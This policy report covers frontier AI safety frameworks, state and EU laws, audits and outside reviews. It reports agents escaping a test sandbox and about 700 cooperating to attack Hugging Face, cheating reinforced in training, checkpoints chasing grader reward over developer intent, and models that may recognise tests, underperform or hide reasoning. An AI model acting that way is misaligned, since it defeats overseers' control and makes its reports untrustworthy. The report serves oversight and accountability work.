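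There is much less evidence about whether companies keep their promises. METR's list shows which of the Seoul signatories published a framework, but not whether they followed it. The clearest record of compliance is still Anthropic's own October 2024 review, which led the company to conclude that it needed to track compliance better and make its policy more flexible.

Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed the main procedures, not whether its decisions were right. A reviewer could therefore confirm that the chief executive, the board and the Trust had all followed the required procedure in weakening a threshold.

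### Taking the decision out of the company's hands

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight.

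The idea for an AI standards body comes from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that the United States create an organization to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he expected industry to provide most of the money for computation and skilled staff. The comparison with FINRA makes the current plan look more accountable than it is, because FINRA answers to a federal agency.

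The safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may launch by early 2027 would set practical benchmarks for their existing safety commitments and help developers test models before release. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies are still considering whether the body should assess models itself. They have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it.

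Shared benchmarks could give words such as "significantly" the same meaning at all three companies and make it harder for one of them to redefine a threshold quietly. They would also help with the collective-action problem, but only among members. Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination for Meta, arguing that each company should take responsibility for its own products. If only three of the five developers in the earlier example halved the risk from their models, the total would fall from 9.6% to 6.8%, which is still above the limit, and it would not fall at all if the models were interchangeable.

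Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, accuses the leading American AI laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules. An exemption limited to minimum safeguards would be easier to defend than one that let companies agree on when to release products.

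A regulator could bind Meta and any other company that declined to join, and it would have no product of its own to release. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough, with countries coordinating their standards. However, ETV Bharat reports that some in the industry doubt that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has enough skilled staff and money to examine frontier models properly. Legislators would also struggle to update detailed thresholds as quickly as Anthropic did in 2026, when it issued five versions of its policy in less than five months.

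Licensed private assessors could supply some of that expertise and revise their tests without new legislation. But if developers could choose their assessors and assessors could set their own thresholds, a developer could look for an assessor with a higher threshold. Licensing would work better if the government set the tolerable level of risk and assessors decided how to test for it.

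## What the laws in force require of developers

The three American states with frontier AI laws are California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). All three leave it to large frontier developers to set capability thresholds and tolerable levels of risk, and require them to write, publish and follow a framework. The European Union also lets developers write their own frameworks but specifies more of the contents.

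The three state acts share most of their wording. All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

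### Duties the states share

A large developer must have a framework that covers ten subjects, including its thresholds, the safeguards it applies after testing, the security of unreleased weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. It must review the framework at least once a year.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report, which can be a system card, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A model used only within the company needs no public report, but large developers must regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months by default. California lets the developer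 choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator must agree to the change.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
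| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual audit | No | No | Yes |

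The fines in the table apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must still report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but none of the acts sets a fine for failing to do so.

The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois are narrow too. They protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer at the invented company Larch who prepared the upgraded Heron for release and noticed that nobody had repeated the test might have to rely on general whistleblower law. Large developers must also let the protected employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that whistleblowers in California can sue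 privately, although only the attorney general can sue over the act's other duties. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

California depends heavily on these employees because it does not require audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to reduce opposition, according to the California State Assembly.

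### A standard the developer wrote

The central provision in all three acts lets the state fine large developers that break their own frameworks. Before 2026, a company that broke such a promise mainly risked embarrassment.

Larch breached the Illinois act when it skipped Heron's second virology test. But if Larch had set its threshold for acting at 90% instead of 50%, Heron's 57% result would have fallen below it, and Larch could have released Heron without filters. The attorney general could object if Larch had failed to describe its thresholds or had lied about the results, but could not object that 90% was a reckless choice.

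A developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, but no state requires the justification to be sound. Based on AGORA's copy of the California act, a company could apparently weaken a commitment, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later.

Large developers also break the law if they make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A vague framework helps the company here too, because it is easier to claim in good faith to have followed a sentence that can be read in several ways.

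OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its designated framework under California law, shows how little a developer can commit to. It describes tiers of dangerous ability but doesn't tie any of them to a specific safeguard. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but doesn't define those levels. It "may" seek input from outside experts, and "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations when a model changes. If Larch had used that last phrase, skipping Heron's second test would probably have been lawful.

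OpenAI's firmer commitments, such as the duty to have safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, are in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. California could therefore have trouble fining OpenAI for breaking the Preparedness Framework alone, unless the company also misled people about what it had done. Keeping two documents is understandable for a company that wants to experiment without being sued over every change, but it leaves the more useful promises largely outside the law.

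Even a firmer promise can be hard to enforce, as a dispute from before OpenAI's current arrangements shows. In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the model had triggered OpenAI's high-risk threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework then required safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. A developer that clarifies a promise in the document announcing a release is, in effect, interpreting the rule after deciding how to act. California does not appear to have brought a case over the release.

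*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing test scores into statutes, but it doesn't justify developers' frameworks that are too vague to violate. New York is best equipped to deal with those. Its act requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California and Illinois require them only to describe how they "approach" it. New York's regulator can also write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements.

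### Incidents that developers must report

The states require reports of four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behavior don't count.

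Under the first definition, Larch would not have to report a foreign intelligence service's theft of Heron's weights until someone was hurt. By then, the thieves could have been running Heron without its filters for months.

The Hugging Face breach is a harder case. No injuries have been reported, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the fourth definition could apply. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, not trying to make them deceive it. The company could argue that the models found a technical way out of the sandbox without deceiving anyone, while a regulator could point to any steps they took to hide their activity. The law's treatment of an incident this serious should not depend on that argument. OpenAI seems to agree that the law is too weak here. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company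 asked California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could break through another organization's security and expose confidential information. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours run from when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's deadline runs from that point or from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The Illinois wording is better suited to a company that has warning signs in its logs but is slow to draw a conclusion from them, as OpenAI was before the July breach.

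### The Illinois audit, step by step

A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. If a developer first passed $500 million in revenue during 2028, it would become a large developer on January 1, 2029, and the audit duty would begin around April 1. The act sets no date by which the first audit must be finished, so some of the first reports may not appear until 2029.

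The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which covers the framework, release reports, summaries of internal risk and false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor could therefore find Larch compliant even if Larch had reported an incident late, unless Larch had also promised in its framework to report on time.

Larch must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The act doesn't mention access to the model itself. An auditor who wanted to rerun Heron's virology test would have to argue that the model was one of those materials. Larch may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for details about weapons or security, but they could slow a review of thousands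 of pages of test logs.

The auditor then writes a report, signed by the lead auditor, on whether Larch has "substantially complied". For Heron, the report would describe the missed test as a material deviation, give Larch's reasons and recommend changes. It must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority, and state what information the auditor reviewed and how.

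Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larch must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why. Larch must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

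The state gets the redacted copy of the audit report. The Illinois act also lets the agency and the attorney general ask for access to the report, but again "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected that the state might sometimes have one, but the act doesn't say how the state would get it. The attorney general could presumably demand the full text in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one, and the redactions might hide the most useful evidence.

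A bad audit report does not by itself lead to a fine. To penalize Larch for the missed test, the attorney general would have to sue it for failing to follow its framework. Failing to have an audit done is a separate violation.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the clause passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. According to the local station Rewind 93.5, amendments had addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency by clarifying the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information.

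### New York's verification bill

State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 that would add yearly outside checks to the RAISE Act. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would avoid several weaknesses of the Illinois clause.

Verifiers would check whether the developer had followed its framework and say where the framework needed more clarity or detail. Their criticism would go on record, though it would not force the developer to rewrite vague language. They would also judge whether the developer's redactions were legitimate and whether its statements to the public or officials were inconsistent with their findings.

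The regulator and the attorney general could inspect the full report on request. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary. The regulator would have to write rules by July 2028 on how much access verifiers get, and from 2029 developers could use only state-accredited verifiers.

The bill still wouldn't let a verifier reject a threshold for being too high. But the state could read the whole report, including the criticism of the framework, and decide whether to write rules under its existing power.

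### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drew up in 2025. Providers that don't sign it must show compliance another way.

The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories still write the tiers themselves, but unlike companies in the American states, they can't leave out any of the four risks.

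OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is also the public summary of its EU framework, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. This appears to fall short of the Code, although the fuller document that OpenAI prepares for European regulators may cover manipulation in more detail.

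The Code also generally requires outside evaluators to test a model before release, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. According to *AI Audits*, a memo comparing the Code with American bills, the Code also requires independent security reviews. OpenAI has signed the Code, but its statement that it "may" consult outside experts is weaker than the Code's standard.

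Developers must give the Commission a report on each model and update it if they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Every six months, OpenAI considers whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip an update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. At the pace of releases in 2026, the last exception could apply often.

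The Code's rules on incidents are stricter than those of the American states. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone is injured.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has the strongest penalties, with a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larch, with revenue of $2 billion, 3% is $60 million, or 60 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois.

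South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes comparable duties. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which probably matters less to a frontier developer than the ministry's attention. The government promised a grace period of at least a year.

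### California's case against OpenAI

California has brought the most important state case so far over frontier model safety, but apparently without using SB 53's penalties. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. Bonta sued on November 16.

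According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organizations' systems. It also claims that this testing was a public nuisance. The 80 incidents that Bonta cites are OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

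Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than one maximum fine under SB 53. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. But the state also wants a court order changing how OpenAI operates and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither.

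The older laws give the state another advantage because proving a nuisance doesn't require showing that OpenAI broke its own framework. Vague wording in the framework is therefore much less of a defense. But no court has yet decided whether unsafe AI testing can be a public nuisance of this kind, so OpenAI could not have looked up the standard in advance, as it could with a clear statutory rule.

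OpenAI denies that it neglected the problem. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesperson told CBS News that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also says it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state counters that nobody knows the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions. If so, the state has not received the information it needs through SB 53's reporting requirements.

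Other states have also turned to general law. A coalition of attorneys general cited consumer protection and data privacy statutes in a letter to OpenAI about the breach, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

### Patchwork, pre-emption and cost

Levi and colleagues describe the state acts as an emerging patchwork that developers must comply with. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonized and so, in effect, a national standard. The second description fits the texts better, because a developer that writes a detailed framework, reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor meets nearly all of the main duties in all three states. It still has to send reports to several agencies, and state laws could diverge further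 if states such as Michigan and Massachusetts, where CSIS lists similar bills, choose different definitions.

In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI developers. Members of Congress also proposed using a defense bill to override state AI laws. Thirty-six attorneys general objected to the proposal (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

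A single federal rule would be simpler, and the state laws allow for one. California and New York can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. Illinois lets developers comply with a federal rule instead of its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits. Overriding the state laws before such a rule exists would remove developers' duties without replacing them.

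Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their programs. If a state's program cost $10 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Nobody knows yet what an Illinois audit will cost, and a thorough one could cost much more than the fee.

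The fines are too small to deter a company that has decided to break its framework. Larch earns $1 million in less than five hours. If releasing Heron a week late reduced that week's revenue by just 3%, Larch would lose more than the maximum first fine. New York's original act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as court orders, according to PYMNTS. The version the governor signed on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), cut the fines by 90% and removed the reference to court orders.

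Supporters can reply that one bad decision may involve several violations, and that a public finding of dishonesty could hurt a company far more than the fine. Both points are fair, but there can be no public finding unless someone outside the company discovers the dishonesty. Raising the fines would do little in California while the state requires no audit, and in Illinois it would matter most if the attorney general could also read the full report.

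## What an audit examines and how long its findings hold

Illinois will require auditors to say whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, but it leaves them to work out how to assess compliance. Auditors have no generally accepted, detailed criteria for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues give the fullest account of how an audit could work.

### From scope to published report

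An audit starts with a contract that sets its scope and the auditor's responsibilities. The auditor then has to make the company's claims specific enough to check. Suppose a company says that "our filters block most requests for weapons help". The auditor has to decide which products this covers, what counts as a request for weapons help, whether a partial answer counts as blocked, and how many requests are "most". The auditor should write down its tests and criteria before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. It should also be free to design its own tests and to widen the scope if it finds something unexpected.

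Larch then provides access to models, documents and staff. The auditor runs its tests, compares the results with Larch's records and interviews the people who made the decisions. If Larch withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the company, as auditors in other fields do. Larch may correct factual errors in the draft report and add missing evidence, but it may not negotiate the conclusions. The board and executives get the full report, and the public gets a summary or a redacted copy.

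METR went through most of these steps in the spring of 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared confidential evidence on March 6 and discussed it with METR in a joint Slack channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and its final text on April 27. METR published the review on May 8, nine weeks after it started.

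Anthropic's main evidence was its survey of 16 employees, and METR could see the questions. The survey asked how likely it was that Opus 4.6 would be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would give the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

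METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, so it published two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction. Anthropic made no redactions, though it could have vetoed publication altogether. METR wants to limit that right to redactions in future.

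### What each kind of access can rule out

An auditor with query access sends prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer would. One successful attack proves that the filters can fail, but a series of failed attacks is much weaker evidence that they work. The auditor learns more if it can switch the filters off. If Heron answers a question only when the filters are off, the filters blocked the answer. If Heron refuses both times, the auditor learns little about the filters.

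Partial access to a model's internals might include the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, samples of its training logs and permission to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, which helps the auditor check whether they were hiding a dangerous ability. Access to internals can also help the auditor detect a model that underperforms because it recognizes a test. To check whether the company supplied a better-behaved version for the audit, the auditor can compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and public models.

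With full access to weights, training data and records of computation, an auditor can also look for models that the company has not mentioned. Take an invented company with 100,000 H100 chips, each running for 90 days at half its peak speed:

100,000 × 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations

If the company's records account for 92% of this computation, the remaining 8% is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model well above the EU's compute threshold. To rule out a hidden training run of 10²⁵ operations, the auditor would need records that account for more than 97%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for computation this completely is technically difficult.

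Records may still not explain why a company made a decision or who objected. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving it none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that frontier developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, still expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter. She and Chiodo also worry that auditors who work alongside the staff will become reluctant to criticize them.

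Access creates risks for both the auditor and the company. An auditor that sends its questions through a company's interface reveals them to the company, which could train on them. In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, tried a way to avoid these risks with Google. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluator's questions.

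Both sides placed their material in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and can prove which code it is running. Each side approved the code in advance. A company could hide proprietary sections of its code if those sections used only approved functions, none of which could access the network. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that an earlier trial with Anthropic and UK AISI, in 2024, used only public material.

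The method still required some trust in Google. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what was running. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small 2025 model that fit on a single chip, and AVERI published no score. Encryption should add less than 5% to the computation, so most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review. The pilot also gave AVERI no more insight into Google's decisions than ordinary queries would have.

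Companies have to trust auditors' security. In August, METR (2026) described how someone had used a researcher's compromised personal machine to steal a key for querying a partner company's models. METR discovered the theft after noticing a large increase in usage, and found no compromise beyond that key. Such keys could be especially valuable to attackers because evaluators sometimes test models without filters.

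### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they can give:

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with or without filters; some internal documents; key staff | Private tests, limited red-teaming, document review | Ready |
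| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Partial internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; safety cases and decision records; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | All weights, training data and relevant records and staff | Continuous monitoring, accounting for computation, reviewing major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
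| 4: very high | Continuous | As for level 3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several independent teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

Auditors at levels 1 and 2 can find mistakes and carelessness, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At level 3, they can detect most concealment. Level 4 is for cases where even a very suspicious party must be able to rely on the result, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

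The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It loosely estimates that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

So far, companies and auditors have tried only individual parts of the higher levels. METR has done level 2 work by reading unredacted safety arguments and questioning the people who wrote them, but its reviews covered particular risks, not the whole company. AVERI's pilot used the kind of hardware proof that level 4 needs, but for a task closer to level 1. Nobody appears to have published a complete level 2 audit, although the paper predicted that such audits would become feasible by mid-2026.

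### One claim at three levels

Larch's claim about its filters shows how much the level can matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that requests for weapons help reach Heron through three products:

| Product | Share of weapons requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 70% | 95% |
| Coding tool with looser filters | 20% | 60% |
| Custom version for one customer, without filters | 10% | 0% |

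**Level 1.** The auditor spends three weeks sending 500 prompts of its own to the chat app, and the filters block 475 of them, or 95%. The sampling margin of error is about two percentage points. The auditor takes Larch's word that its other products have the same protection.

**Level 2.** Over several months, the auditor reads Larch's safety case, interviews engineers and learns that the coding tool has its own filter settings. It tests that product too, and weights the results by the number of requests:

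(70 × 95% + 20 × 60%) ÷ 90 ≈ 87%

The auditor also repeats some of Larch's tests. Larch had reported that the filters block 99% of requests, but the auditor finds that Larch measured this with prompts it had also used to build the filters. The auditor doesn't learn about the custom version, because Larch left it off the list of products.

**Level 3.** The auditor can examine records of every copy of Heron in use, so it finds the custom version:

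(70 × 95% + 20 × 60% + 10 × 0%) ÷ 100 = 78.5%

The share of requests that get through is now 21.5%, more than four times the 5% that the first auditor found. A larger sample at level 1 would not have helped, because the missing products caused almost all of the error. Larch's claim is still true at every level, since the 78.5% of requests that are blocked count as "most". An auditor who accepted that word when agreeing on the scope would have to report that the claim was accurate.

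### Why auditing one model can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use the term abstraction error for a wrong conclusion about a company drawn from a correct finding about one part of it. The custom version of Heron is an example of an unseen model. Companies also have research prototypes, older versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. One such prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release, contributed most to the Hugging Face breach. A fully accurate audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed that prototype.

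A change in settings can alter the risk even if the weights stay the same. A company might give a model a new tool, relax a filter or start sending some users to a different model. An auditor therefore has to keep checking that the configuration it tested is the one people use.

An audit can also miss dangers that appear only when the parts of a system are considered together. A user might split a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions and ask each one in a separate chat, so that no single conversation would alarm an auditor. Testing one copy of a model would not have revealed the cooperation between copies in the Hugging Face incident. An audit can also overestimate risk if it ignores the controls around a model, since strong controls may keep the risk low even when the model has worrying abilities.

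A company can also protect its public interface well but its weights badly. An auditor who tested only the interface would report favorably on safeguards that a thief with a copy of the weights could bypass. The paper therefore recommends examining a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its decision-making together.

### External reviews so far

Most published reviews whose reviewers had access to confidential material concern Anthropic. The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

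METR had more information when it reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and a draft of an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It doubted that Anthropic's tests would reliably reveal bad behavior in a model that could recognize when it was being tested, and thought a small staff survey was weak evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. It also wanted stronger tests of whether the model could conceal its reasoning.

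Anthropic had redacted five passages, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR considered all five redactions reasonable, although it thought the company could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. This review helps readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

METR withdrew or downgraded some objections after private correspondence. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks but that people had checked those separately. In another case, Anthropic disclosed flaws in one of its experiments, which made METR slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on these points because the evidence is not in the public report. METR (2026)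 expected Anthropic to revise that report to resemble the version METR had received on March 3.

In both 2026 reviews, METR was reassured partly because people had used Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a major incident. An auditor who has to reach a conclusion before release won't have that evidence.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was a different kind of review because OpenAI let outsiders examine an incident that had already happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice when the first data proved insufficient. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, according to Redwood Research's publication of the same title (2026).

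The outsiders counted far more attacking agents than the one or two previously reported, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text. OpenAI used their work in its analysis and hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings. However, MINT reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose during training. OpenAI's investigation found that complex cheating had become more common in a training run that contributed to the model, and that later training reinforced it. Nobody outside the company has published a check of that account.

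A model might behave badly partway through training and then learn to hide it before anyone tests the finished version, so Apollo Research wants outside assessors to examine training runs. It proposes giving them access to checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), to the training data and the model's attempts at its tasks, and to records of how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo has tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint favored what the grader would reward over what the developer wanted 40% of the time, and a late checkpoint did so 87% of the time. These assessments could run alongside training and need not delay a release, but companies would have to show outsiders some of their most valuable information.

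Anthropic's current policy requires it to commission an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewer gets a nearly unredacted copy within a week of the board getting it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. METR needed 39 days just to send a full draft of its review of one section. Anthropic can't restrict what these reviewers publish, except for confidential information.

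Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. Its November finding that it had met the threshold was not about a particular model, so it is unclear whether its next Risk Report will need a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but had not done so for the August report (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result of its separate yearly compliance review, and the company doesn't appear to have published it.

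### How findings go stale

The subject of an audit can change quickly, as Anthropic's record in 2026 shows. The dates of the policy versions come from Anthropic and its current policy.

| 2026 | New models | Policy version | Outside reviews and Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0 | First Risk Report |
| March | | | METR's review of the sabotage report |
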